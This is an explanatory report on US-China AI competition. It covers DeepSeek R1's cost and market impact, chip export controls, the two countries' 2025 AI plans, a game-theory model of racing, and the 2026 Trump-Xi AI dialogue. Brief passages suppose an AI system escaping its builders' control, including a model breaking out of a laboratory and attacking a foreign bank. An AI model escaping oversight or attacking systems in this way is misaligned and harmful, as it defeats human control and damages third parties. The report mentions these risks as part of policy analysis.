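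Estimates of DeepSeek's hardware were far higher. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek and High-Flyer had access to about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation, including weaker versions made for China, and had spent well over $500 million on them. The Hoover study also mentions a figure "closer to half a billion dollars". These are informed guesses, and they cover chips that the company could use for many purposes over several years. If the guess of 50,000 is right, V3's training run used about 4% of them. The $5.6 million and half-billion figures can both be true, but the second is more useful to a government judging how easily others could repeat what DeepSeek did.

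V3's final training run still looks cheap next to GPT-4's. *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models, cites estimates of $50–100 million for training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. V3 came out 21 months later, was a better model, and cost perhaps a tenth as much to train.

### A reaction a week late

Six days after R1's release, Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist and ally of President Trump, posted that it was "AI's Sputnik moment". His firm invests in AI start-ups, which stood to gain from cheap open models and from a government anxious to help. By then DeepSeek's app had reached the top of Apple's download chart, as Hetzner reported in *Marc Andreessen warns Chinese ChatGPT rival DeepSeek is ‘AI’s Sputnik moment’* (2025). The app's popularity probably brought R1 to the attention of people who don't read technical papers.

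The next day, Monday 27 January, Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value, about 17%, which Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* describes as the biggest one-day loss of any company in American stock market history. American shares overall fell by more than $1 trillion. Investors had assumed that better AI would need ever more Nvidia chips, and R1 cast doubt on that. Robert Trager, an Oxford researcher on AI governance, gave a slightly different explanation in Meyer's *Trump seemed blindsided by the sudden rise of Chinese AI service DeepSeek* (2025). He thought the market was reacting to the idea that a "fast follower" could capture much of the benefit of AI without paying to be first. That would hurt the leading companies even if they kept their lead.

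Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, spoke the same day about "today's announcement from China", according to the Congressional Record's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). R1 was already a week old, and the new development that day was the fall in share prices. Schumer followed with a longer speech, which the Senate Democrats published as *Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On The Need To Expand Bipartisan Efforts*. In it he made all four of the claims that "Sputnik moment" implies: few could have imagined what DeepSeek had done; it was now "all but official" that China was catching up; a country that fell behind in AI would fall behind everywhere, including militarily; and Congress should pass laws and invest. His evidence best supported his claim that China was catching up. He offered none for his claim that falling behind in AI meant falling behind everywhere, and he noted that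 AI had already been his priority in the previous Congress.

Trump was calmer. He told House Republicans that Monday that R1 should be "a wake-up call for our industries", but he also thought it would be good news if AI could cost less. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, told Bloomberg Government that the United States was "on the right track" but had to stay ahead (*China's DeepSeek AI Model Triggers Urgency, Skepticism on Hill*).

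David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, argued that R1 proved Trump right to rescind President Biden's executive order on AI safety. In his view, the order had held American companies back while China imposed no such rules on Chinese companies. But as Meyer points out, China had recently adopted extensive safety regulations for AI companies. The timing also weakens Sacks's argument, since Trump rescinded the order on the same day that DeepSeek released R1.

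It is also unclear how the order could have stopped an American company from building something similar. It mainly required developers to report their plans and safety tests to the government, and only for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. V3 took about a thirtieth of that, so a company building an American R1 would not have had to report it. Sacks could still argue that the order discouraged investment more generally, or that it would have led to stricter rules later, but R1 is not evidence for either claim.

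Congress responded much less to R1 than it had to Sputnik. It created no agency comparable to NASA or ARPA and passed nothing like the education act of 1958. A House subcommittee did hold a hearing on 8 April, called "DeepSeek: A Deep Dive", with four witnesses (Hendrix and Lennett, *Transcript*, 2025). One of them, Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, asked in his written testimony, "Was DeepSeek a 'Sputnik moment'?" He recommended action on research, energy and talent.

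Commentators in China were delighted. ThePrint, an Indian news site, quoted one fund manager who thought DeepSeek had relieved worries at home and caused panic among the big American companies, and another who thought it had made China a global leader in AI. Both fund managers had money to invest in Chinese technology, as Andreessen did in American start-ups.

### Had the export controls failed?

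Since 2022 the United States had restricted sales of advanced chips to China, partly to prevent what DeepSeek now seemed to have done. People drew three different conclusions.

Some decided that the export controls were futile, or even that they had helped China by forcing its engineers to use chips more efficiently. V3 gives the second view some support, since DeepSeek worked hard to get around the H800's slow links and might not have bothered if it could have bought H100s. But the shortage may still have hurt DeepSeek, which had itself described access to chips as its biggest constraint.

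Sam Bresnick, a research fellow at Georgetown University, thought it was too early to judge. He told Meyer that the controls had so far reduced China's training capacity by only 10–15%, and might need another year or two to have their full effect. He said the difference would grow as American companies installed newer chips that China could not buy. This is a reasonable account of how the controls work, though no Chinese success in early 2025 could count against it. People could, however, check his prediction later.

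Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued in an essay that January that the cost of V3 was roughly what one should have expected. He estimated that better methods were cutting the cost of reaching a given level of ability about fourfold each year. V3 came close to American models that were seven to ten months older and cost a good deal less, though the saving was far smaller than people were suggesting. He thought the unusual part was that a Chinese company had been the first to demonstrate the expected saving.

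Amodei's company competes with DeepSeek, and he was using the essay to defend export controls, so his rate should be checked against other figures. If costs fall fourfold each year, they fall about elevenfold in 21 months. That would reduce GPT-4's estimated cost of $50–100 million to $4–9 million, and V3's final run cost $5.6 million, which is within that range. Because V3 was also the better model, DeepSeek was probably somewhat ahead of the trend, but not by enough to suggest that it had found a different way of building AI. The GPT-4 estimate is rough, and the trend was measured by someone with a stake in the answer, but the scaling-law calculation supports the same conclusion using a different method.

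Amodei's explanation is compatible with either view of the controls. If costs fall fourfold a year for everyone, a country with few chips can reach last year's frontier cheaply, while a country with many can use the same savings to advance the frontier. Whether the controls failed depends on their purpose. They did not stop China from building a very good model, but if the aim was to keep China some months behind, R1 alone could not show whether they had worked. CAISI found that DeepSeek's V4 was about eight months behind in April 2026, which fits Bresnick's prediction better than the idea that the controls were useless. But CAISI used different tests from those in the comparison with o1, and DeepSeek is only one of several Chinese developers.

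### Nvidia and American spending afterwards

Investors who sold Nvidia because they expected AI to need fewer chips were wrong, at least for the next two years. The company's value was back above its January level by the summer. In July 2025 Nvidia became the first company worth $4 trillion, and in October it passed $5 trillion.

American companies did not cut their spending either. OpenAI and its partners had announced Stargate, a $500 billion plan for data centres, on 21 January, the day after R1's release and before most people had heard of the model. Within two weeks of the market fall, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta had set out plans to invest a combined $300 billion or more in 2025, about a third more than in 2024, mainly in data centres and equipment.

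Cheaper training did not mean fewer chips, partly because a reasoning model like R1 gets better answers by writing more, and every token it writes takes computation. The mathematical examples that DeepSeek used to train R1 averaged about 6,100 tokens each, and the general ones about 1,400. A company that serves such a model to millions of people needs a lot of chips, however little it spent on the final training run. Reinforcement learning also gave developers a new way to use extra compute to improve models, and lower prices made AI worth using for more tasks. Trump's remark that cheaper AI could be a good thing has proved more accurate than the market's first reaction.

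### One chip, four readings

In *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged* (2026), Shuxian Liu and David Gray Widder study how different groups interpreted the same hardware. They compare four bodies of text from the months after R1's release: US government documents, articles from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, posts on the American forum Reddit, and posts on Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site. In each, they examine how people connected a physical thing, such as a chip, a data centre or a file of weights, to a political story about national sovereignty, scale or openness, and describe the dominant way of talking about it.

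American officials saw Nvidia's chips as a means of limiting Chinese AI, but worried that the export controls were being evaded. In a report, a House committee accused Nvidia of designing chips to skirt the controls, and asked whether restricted ones were reaching China through Singapore. Xinhua presented the controls as a failed blockade, and wrote that DeepSeek had shattered the "illusion" that they could hold Chinese AI back. Reddit users talked about Nvidia's share price. On Zhihu, engineers who cheered for DeepSeek also pointed out that it still depended on CUDA, Nvidia's software for running AI on its chips.

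This is an interpretation of what people wrote, so it shows how each group argued better than how many people held each view. Reddit and Zhihu attract people who like technology, and neither represents a whole country. Within those limits, the comparison shows that opinion did not simply divide by nationality. The engineers on Zhihu were more sober than Xinhua, which had hailed R1 as coming out of nowhere and putting China in the lead. They were also closer to the truth, since R1 trailed o1 on several tests and led clearly on none, and DeepSeek had trained it on American-designed chips.

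Liu and Widder conclude that talk of a race and the building of infrastructure reinforce each other, because officials cite the race to justify spending, restrictions and new institutions, and then cite those as proof that there is a race. In their view, the race "is not a fact that the commentary describes".

Export controls are their best example. The American government restricted chip exports because it saw AI as a contest with China. Nvidia then designed a weaker chip for the Chinese market, DeepSeek trained a good model on it, and members of Congress treated the result as a reason for tighter controls. Each step is on record, and a government that had never seen AI as a race would have had no reason to restrict the chips. But the last step doesn't have to be circular, because anyone who thinks a control is useful has an ordinary reason to close a loophole in it.

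The evidence is weaker for data centres. Politicians did use the language of a race to support building them. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), which argues that this language has led Washington to sacrifice safety rules, quotes a House Republican saying at a hearing on data centres and electricity that "we are in an arms race with China for artificial intelligence". At a Senate hearing in May 2025, leading members of both parties talked about beating China. Such talk can help a company get permits, power lines and lighter regulation. However, according to Transformer, American fears of losing an AI race go back to 2017, several years before the data-centre boom began. Private companies pay for most of the construction and hope to earn the money back from customers. Showing that the talk drives the building would require finding projects that companies would have dropped without it,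 and Liu and Widder's texts cannot identify such projects.

They are more convincing about how officials reacted to R1's efficiency. Before January 2025, the argument for building quickly was that better AI needed ever more compute. Then a Chinese company came close to the frontier with much less compute than people had assumed was necessary, and American officials concluded that the country should build even faster. It looks suspicious when opposite facts lead to the same policy. There was a respectable argument for building faster, since cheaper AI did increase the demand for chips, and the companies that kept building had customers for what they built. But few of the politicians who called for a faster build-out that winter made that argument, and most just said that China was catching up.

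## America's AI Action Plan and China's AI Plus: is it one race?

In the summer after R1's release, the American and Chinese governments each published a national plan for AI. The White House released *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) on 23 July under the title "Winning the Race". In its opening lines, three senior officials declared that the United States was in a race for "global dominance" in AI and had to win it, as it had won the space race. Five weeks later China's cabinet, the State Council (2025), published its "AI Plus" policy for using AI in nearly every part of the economy and society. The policy did not name a rival or describe a race.

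If only one of the two governments thinks it is racing, the usual American interpretation of a strong Chinese model may be wrong.

### Two plans side by side

The American plan has three parts. To speed up innovation, federal agencies are to cut regulations and consider limiting AI funding for states with strict AI laws. To build infrastructure, they are to issue permits faster for data centres, chip factories and power plants. Abroad, they are to help American companies sell complete AI packages, from chips to applications, to friendly countries, while tightening controls on what adversaries can buy.

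AI Plus covers six fields: science, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, government and international cooperation. Unlike the White House, the State Council set targets with dates.

| | America's AI Action Plan | China's AI Plus |
|---|---|---|
| Published | 23 July 2025 | 26 August 2025 |
| Goal | "Global dominance" in AI | An "intelligent economy" and "smart society" |
| Dated targets | None | Uptake of AI devices and agents above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030; full entry into the "intelligent economy" by 2035 |
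| AGI | No mention | No mention |
| Open models | Support, partly for their "geostrategic value" | Support, including course credit for students who contribute |
| Chips | Tighter export controls and more American factories | Chinese AI chips and very large computing clusters |
| International rules | Resist Chinese influence and burdensome regulation | The United Nations as the main channel |

The Chinese targets are imprecise. The State Council counts cars, phones, computers, robots, household appliances and wearable devices as "smart terminals", but does not explain what the 70% is a percentage of. If a new phone with a built-in assistant counts, much of the progress toward the target will come from people replacing old phones as usual. The White House defines winning as having the largest AI "ecosystem", but gives no number or date, so nobody will be able to tell from the plan alone whether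 the United States has won.

America's AI Action Plan is about winning an AI race, but it leaves out AGI. The White House does want America to have "the most powerful AI systems in the world", and it asks the intelligence agencies to watch foreign frontier projects. The Biden and Trump administrations both spoke of a race with China, but they had different goals. Some of President Biden's officials thought that AGI might come soon and give lasting dominance to whoever built it first. Trump's advisers disagreed. Sriram Krishnan called the idea that AGI was imminent "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong", according to Transformer. David Sacks said that winning meant that "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's".

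The plans also have more in common than their titles suggest. The White House thinks the main obstacle to benefiting from AI is slow adoption by large organisations, such as those in healthcare, which is close to the State Council's concern. The State Council also calls for breakthroughs in AI chips, giant computing clusters and new model designs, all of which would help a country build frontier models. The two documents are poorly summarised by the common claim that America is chasing AGI while China is spreading AI through its economy, although the claim describes American companies fairly well.

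China's 15th Five-Year Plan, which sets national priorities for 2026 to 2030, followed in March 2026. In it, the government promises to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Transformer reads this as a sign that Beijing has not committed to any particular approach, and adds that the Chinese term is closer to "general-purpose AI" and sounds less dramatic than "AGI" does in English. Both points are fair, but AI Plus had left out general AI altogether seven months earlier, so official interest in it was small but new.

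### The case that the race is an American story

The Transformer investigation draws on a paper by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI governance, and three colleagues. They dispute the story that both countries are rushing towards AGI and that the first to get there will gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead so large that the loser can never recover. Ó hÉigeartaigh calls this story a "dangerous fiction", though he and his colleagues do not deny that American and Chinese companies compete.

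Chinese officials' writing about AI is part of the evidence. The National Development and Reform Commission, the country's top economic planning body, compared AI in the People's Daily to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. Those technologies made countries richer and stronger over decades, and using them widely mattered more than having them first. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told Transformer that the Communist Party has long asked what AI can do for its economic, political and social goals in five years' time.

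Official writing is weak evidence by itself, because a government racing to build a decisive weapon would have good reason to keep it secret. What the state does with its chips is harder to hide. Chinese companies are short of advanced chips, and those they have are scattered among many competing firms. A government determined to reach AGI first would be tempted to gather them into one project, yet Transformer found no concerted move to do so. The State Council does want to coordinate computing across the country, but to make it cheap and available to everyone.

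Chinese companies also have far less money to spend. Zhipu, the maker of the GLM models, had raised about $2 billion from its funding rounds and stock-market listing, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI.

Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes how Chinese companies compete instead on efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in physical machines. Quantisation saves computing power by storing a model's parameters as less precise numbers. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about 2,000 gigabytes at the usual 16 bits per parameter, but only 500 at 4 bits. Moonshot AI built this into training, so its model works in the smaller format from the start. In physical AI, Baidu, WeRide and Pony.ai are expanding their robotaxi services to cities around the world, and several companies are preparing to make humanoid robots by the thousand. ByteDance and the phone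 maker ZTE launched a phone whose assistant can operate other apps, although such phones have had trouble getting access to WeChat, China's dominant messaging app.

Brookings concedes that Chinese companies took this path partly because American export controls and a shortage of capital kept them from matching American spending on chips. That weakens the arguments based on money and efficiency, since a country that badly wanted AGI but could not buy enough chips would also try to get more out of each one and promote uses that need fewer. The lack of a national project to pool chips is better evidence, because a shortage is a reason to pool them. But it isn't conclusive, since Beijing may think that several rival companies will progress faster than one state laboratory.

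Transformer also has a position in this debate. Its main funder is Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), a foundation that works on catastrophic risks and has close links with Anthropic. Transformer discloses this, and its article is quite critical of Anthropic's chief executive.

### How companies used the China argument

Whatever Beijing intends, American companies have found the race useful. As early as 2017, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up, according to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

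In 2024, opponents of a California bill, SB 1047, used the argument against regulation. The bill would have made developers test their most powerful models for dangers before release. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that urged Californians to oppose it because it would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. His main stated objection was that it singled out models by their size and cost rather than by how people used them, so the China argument alone doesn't explain the veto. A year later he signed a milder law.

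OpenAI used the argument more broadly in its submission on the AI Action Plan. The submission mentioned China more than 30 times and tied every proposal to it, including faster construction of data centres, more use of AI in government and looser copyright rules for training data. Some of these links make sense. If Chinese developers can train on books without paying for them, an American developer that has to pay is at a disadvantage. But the same reasoning would justify removing almost any cost that an American company bears, so it can't help a government decide which rules are worth keeping. The White House plan included faster construction and government adoption but left copyright out. Since the White House had its own reasons to want data centres, the overlap does not show that OpenAI changed anyone's mind.

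Lobbyists then used the argument in advertising and elections. The American Edge Project, which Meta funds, ran Facebook and television advertisements in 2025 about the AI race with China, and its head warned that a patchwork of state laws would help China surge ahead. In August 2025 OpenAI's Greg Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz launched Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that can raise unlimited money for election campaigns). It raised more than $100 million, partly to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority".

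Companies have also used China to argue for opposite policies. Anthropic wants tighter export controls so that China cannot overtake the United States. Nvidia, which wants to sell more chips, calls the controls misguided and says that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Samm Sacks, who studies Chinese technology policy at the think tank New America, described an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done." This is a good reason to distrust appeals to China as a guide to policy, but it does not settle whether China is racing.

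### The case that the race is real

China set its goal of leading in AI independently of American lobbyists. In 2017, five years before Washington imposed its broad controls on AI chips, the State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030.

Some of the most important people in Chinese AI do talk about AGI. Brookings names Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, and Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, as exceptions to the general lack of interest. DeepSeek made the model that set off the alarm in 2025, and Alibaba makes the most popular family of open-weight models. Wu told Alibaba's cloud conference in September 2025 that AGI was only a beginning and that the final goal was a superintelligence that could improve itself. Transformer reports that Zhipu's leaders have also said they want AGI.

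The argument about pooled computing is also weaker than it first seems, because Washington has not pooled its companies' chips either. In 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI, but the Action Plan left development to private companies, and people still see America as racing. If a country can race through its companies, then what Liang and Wu want matters at least as much as what the planning commission writes in the People's Daily. One difference is that the largest American companies have so many chips that they hardly need pooling.

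Chinese AI could threaten a rival even if China prefers practical uses. A model that is good at repairing a factory's software is likely to be good at finding weaknesses in someone else's software. AI Plus itself covers the use of AI for "maintaining and shaping national security". Military planners in Washington have to consider what China could do with a stronger model, whatever the Chinese government intended when it supported the company that built it.

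In a 2024 essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei proposed that a group of democracies should develop AI quickly while restricting their rivals' access to chips. They would then offer other countries a share of the benefits in return for moving towards democracy, and would have the stronger military if those countries refused. In September 2026 he was still warning of the dangers of a Chinese lead. His case requires only that an authoritarian government would use a large lead if it got one, not that China is pursuing AGI now, and it would be rash to assume that such a government wouldn't use it. His step from a better model to military dominance is weaker, and Bauschard's objections still apply to it. His strategy also depends on China being either willing to accept second place or unable to do anything about it.

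The Hill reported in July 2025 that observers outside the government generally thought the administration was not exaggerating the race or the importance of winning it. One person it quoted, who worked for the investment firm Wedbush Securities, called the competition "an AI arms race".

Both sides have good evidence, partly because they are talking about different contests. Chinese companies are competing with American ones to build better general-purpose models, and their government wants the country to lead in AI. There is much less evidence that the Chinese state is making an all-out effort to reach AGI first. A new Chinese model is evidence only of the competition between companies, even when an American politician cites it as proof of such a state effort.

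### Does a race need two willing runners?

A country can lose a race it did not know it was in, or race against a rival that is not racing. Eisenhower did not think he was racing to launch the first satellite, but the United States still lost prestige when the Soviet Union did it first. After Sputnik, Americans rushed to build missiles to match a Soviet force that Soviet leaders had decided not to build. If the first country to reach some level of AI would gain a great deal, a government can reasonably worry even about a rival that is advancing slowly toward it. The government still needs to know how fast the rival is moving, because hurrying has drawbacks.

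*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes three dangers of such a race. The first is that the United States could lose, since at most one country can win. The second is that the race could start a war. Each side might fear that the other was about to gain the means to find its nuclear submarines or shoot down its missiles, and because AI is much harder to count than aircraft or warheads, the two sides could easily disagree about who was stronger. The third is that a country in a hurry could build something far more intelligent than people and lose control of it. James Fearon, a political scientist cited in the paper, doubts that even a superintelligence could overcome the countermeasures that protect nuclear forces. But Rendall and colleagues point out that an unfounded fear of a first strike can still make a government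 quick to attack in a crisis.

They think China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence" and that the United States should avoid provoking it. This assumes American words and actions can change what China does. A small calculation with invented numbers shows when that would be true.

Suppose each government can race or hold back. It values the outcome at 4 if both hold back, 3 if it races alone, 2 if both race, and 0 if it holds back while the other races. Let *p* be its estimate of the probability that the other side will race.

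- Racing is worth 2*p* + 3(1 − *p*) on average, or 3 − *p*.
- Holding back is worth 4(1 − *p*), or 4 − 4*p*.

Racing is the better choice for a government whenever *p*, the probability that the other will race, is above one third. Two governments that would both rather hold back will therefore race if each thinks the other is fairly likely to. A national plan that begins by promising to win can raise the other government's estimate of *p*.

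If racing alone is instead worth 5, because the winner would dominate the loser for good, then racing has an expected value of 5 − 3*p*, which is more than 4 − 4*p* for every value of *p*. Each government then races whatever it believes about the other, and reassurance is useless. Game theorists call the first situation a stag hunt and the second a prisoner's dilemma. Much of the disagreement between Amodei and Ó hÉigeartaigh is about which game better describes the AI race, which depends on whether a winner would gain lasting dominance. If both governments thought that a rushed superintelligence might escape its builder's control, racing alone would be worth less to them, and the prisoner's dilemma could become a stag hunt again.

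There is a little evidence that American rhetoric has affected China. Sacks was at an AI conference in Shanghai when the White House released the Action Plan, and a Chinese participant said its opening line made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety rules. This is believable, but it is only one remark. American actions have probably had more effect. According to Brookings, after Washington loosened its controls on the H200, an advanced Nvidia chip, Beijing limited imports of it to protect China's own chip industry. Beijing would have had less reason to do so if it had expected to be able to buy American chips indefinitely. But China has wanted to lead in AI since 2017, so American policy can at most have strengthened an existing ambition.

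### Who uses the models

If winning means that the world runs on your technology, as Sacks said, then adoption should decide the race. The two countries were closer in adoption than in computing power when they published their plans. The China Internet Network Information Center, a state body, counted 515 million users of generative AI in June 2025, or 36.5% of the population. The Pew Research Center found earlier that year that 34% of American adults had used ChatGPT at least once. These figures can't be used to rank the two countries, because Pew asked adults about one product, while the Chinese count included people of all ages who used any such service. Neither figure measures how much work people did with AI, and both are now out of date.

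Open-weight models are clearer evidence of China's reach abroad. Chinese models lead in total downloads on Hugging Face, and Brookings reports that early in 2026 developers were uploading more new models derived from Chinese models than from American ones. Alibaba's Qwen has replaced Meta's Llama as the most popular family of open models. Developers from Japan to Africa build on Chinese models, as do a growing number of Silicon Valley start-ups. Brian Chesky, the head of Airbnb, said that his company's customer service agent relies heavily on Qwen, which he called "fast and cheap".

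After a security breach in July 2026, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, to investigate. Companies can use open-weight models without sending sensitive records to a supplier. The White House cites this advantage in the Action Plan as a reason for wanting good American open models.

Download counts are an imperfect measure of use. A company may download a model once and serve millions of people with it, and some downloaded models are never used. The counts also leave out closed models such as GPT and Claude. Even so, China's lead in open models may last. Developers who have built products on Qwen have some reason to stay with it, and Chinese cloud companies such as Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent are expanding abroad to sell services around these models.

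### The argument against slowing down

In September 2026 prominent people in technology and politics spent weeks calling for stricter regulation of AI. President Trump replied, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and insisted that America was ahead of China and would stay there. Mark Zuckerberg had stressed the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals" in an essay that August. Rendall and colleagues cite both men as evidence of how entrenched the idea of a race had become.

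The argument against slowing down is that if American companies stop and Chinese ones don't, China will catch up. How much it would catch up depends on the size of the lead and on how Chinese companies make progress. If the lead is seven months, the average in Epoch AI's index, and American companies pause for three, the lead falls to about four months if Chinese companies continue at the same speed. If they depend partly on distilling American models, they will slow down once they have learned what they can from the latest one, and the lead will shrink by less. A one-year pause could eliminate the lead, as could a three-month pause if the lead were only two months.

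The race argument therefore has more force against a long halt by one country than against a safety test that takes a few weeks. It has hardly any against a slowdown that both countries agree to and can check, because that would leave the gap roughly where it was. Checking would be difficult, though, because neither country's officials can see what the other's laboratories are training.

### Trump and Xi discuss AI

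Trump's government was negotiating with China while he was talking about winning. Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* records that Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. The dialogue would be the first of its kind under Trump, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026).

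Chinese state media and other commentators claimed that Washington wanted the talks because it feared Beijing was getting ahead, Asia Times (2026) reported in July. They pointed to the AI partnerships China had just formed with 28 countries, mostly poorer ones, at a conference in Shanghai. They had an interest in making China look strong, and they offered little evidence about American motives. But they too were describing a race between the two countries, so the idea was no longer only American.

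The two presidents met again in Washington in late September. Their governments agreed to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI, and to set up a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said that both sides had adopted this term, which Trump prefers to "artificial intelligence". ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both governments' versions, and the Chinese one refers to an "AI Dialogue" and a channel for "AI incidents". The American wording is not proof that the two governments had begun to negotiate about superintelligence in the usual sense.

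Some people compared the channel to the hotline between Washington and Moscow during the Cold War. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would count and what each side would have to tell the other. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, reported that at talks before the summit the Americans had proposed alerts for incidents that threaten national security. A model that broke out of a laboratory's computers and attacked a bank abroad would presumably qualify. It is much less certain that a government would report such an attack by its own best model, since the report would also reveal to its rival what the model could do.

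Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser and one of the three officials who signed the Action Plan, quickly set limits, writing that "international dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The United States had also asked the G20, the group of large economies, not to govern AI. The administration was willing to talk to Beijing about avoiding accidents but not to accept rules that might slow American companies, which is a consistent position for a government that thinks it is winning a race.

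By November the agenda had grown. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a speech on the 10th that the talks would cover how to assess advanced models before companies deploy them and how to maintain human oversight, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). Trump and Xi held their third meeting of the year in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported an agreement on basic safety rules but didn't detail what they would require. The Chinese account of the meeting contained only a pledge to cooperate more on AI, according to China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026).

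The meeting was friendly, but the two countries remained at odds over chips. Washington had tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced technology only days before, and China's commerce ministry was threatening countermeasures. Zhu Feng, an international relations scholar at Nanjing University, thought the meeting was the friendliest of the year between the two presidents, but he did not expect it to change America's decision to compete with China.

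## Chip export controls and the balance of computing power

Washington tightened its chip export restrictions days before the Shenzhen summit, continuing a series that began in October 2022. The United States makes few advanced AI chips domestically, but it can influence who buys them because their manufacturers rely on American designs, software or tools. It claims legal authority over foreign goods made with such technology.

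### Who controls each step of production

American companies design most of the world's AI chips. Stanford HAI (2026) attributes more than 60% of global AI compute to Nvidia and much of the rest to Google and Amazon. MacroPolo's *AI Chips Supply Chain Map* puts the American share of chip design at 85% and the Chinese share at 5%. Design is still the step at which China depends least on foreigners, since Huawei, Cambricon and several other Chinese companies can design a usable AI chip, though they find manufacturing harder.

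The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures almost every leading AI chip. SMIC, the leading Chinese manufacturer, fits about half as many transistors (the switches that do the computing) into the same area as TSMC does. Epoch AI's study of Huawei gives 113 million transistors per square millimetre for SMIC's best process in mass production, and 224 million for the TSMC process used for Nvidia's newest chips.

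The difference comes mainly from lithography, which uses light to print circuit patterns on silicon. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes machines that produce it. Export restrictions prevent China from buying them. SMIC instead uses older machines and exposes the same layer several times, which is slower, costs more and spoils more chips. Epoch AI does not expect Chinese-made extreme ultraviolet machines to matter until after 2030.

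AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacks of memory chips placed right beside the processor. Without it, a fast processor is idle much of the time because data reaches it too slowly. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, make most of the world's supply, and the American company Micron makes most of the rest. The United States restricted sales of HBM to China in December 2024, but Chinese companies had already stockpiled more than 10 million stacks. Their main domestic supplier, CXMT, is only beginning to produce HBM in quantity.

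China has some leverage of its own. Ruberry (2026), in *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China*, reports that China has about 90% of the rare earths that chipmakers need and supplies more than 5% of the equipment and materials that American chipmakers buy. But Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to a disruption in semiconductor supply.

### The rules since October 2022

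In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began to require licences, which it would normally refuse, for selling China any chip that exceeded limits on both computing speed and the rate of data exchange with other chips (600 gigabytes a second). Nvidia then sold China the H800, a version of the H100 with the same computing speed but with its links to other chips slowed from 900 gigabytes a second to 400. DeepSeek trained V3 and R1 on H800s.

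In October 2023 the department dropped the limit on links and judged chips mainly by their arithmetic speed, which ruled out the H800. Nvidia then made the H20, which had about 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed but faster memory. The H20 was poor for training but good for serving users, because a model has to read its parameters from memory for every token it generates. China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s before the United States restricted them too. Their combined arithmetic speed equaled that of only 220,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026).

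The Biden administration extended the controls to most of the world in January 2025, a week before it left office. Under its "diffusion rule", eighteen close allies could buy chips freely, China and other countries under arms embargoes could buy almost none, and everyone else faced limits on how many they could buy. On 13 May, two days before companies had to comply, Trump's Commerce Department announced that it was withdrawing the rule.

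Trump's policy on sales to China then changed several times. In April 2025 his government required licences for the H20, which stopped the sales, and in July it said it would grant the licences. Nvidia's H20 sales fell by $4 billion in the quarter ending that month, and it sold no H20s in China, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. Beijing then restricted H20 imports. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the much stronger H200, with the American government taking a 25% cut. The Commerce Department began considering licences case by case in January 2026, and Beijing again limited imports.

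| Chip | Arithmetic (H100 = 1) | Memory speed (terabytes a second) | Sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1 | 3.4 | Restricted since October 2022 |
| H800 | 1 | 3.4 | Restricted since October 2023 |
| H20 | 0.15 | 4.0 | Restricted in April 2025, eased in July |
| H200 | 1 | 4.8 | Considered case by case since January 2026 |
| B300 (Blackwell) | about 2.5 | 8.0 | Restricted |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | about 0.5 | 4.0 | Chinese-made |

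On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department announced the latest rule, which covers chips outside China. Its 132 pages restrict overseas data centres that serve companies from China and other embargoed countries. Sellers also need new licences to supply Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the department saw a "higher-than-normal risk" that buyers would pass the chips on (Johnson 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). All five countries were in the middle group under the diffusion rule, so Trump's government has restored some of the restrictions it withdrew.

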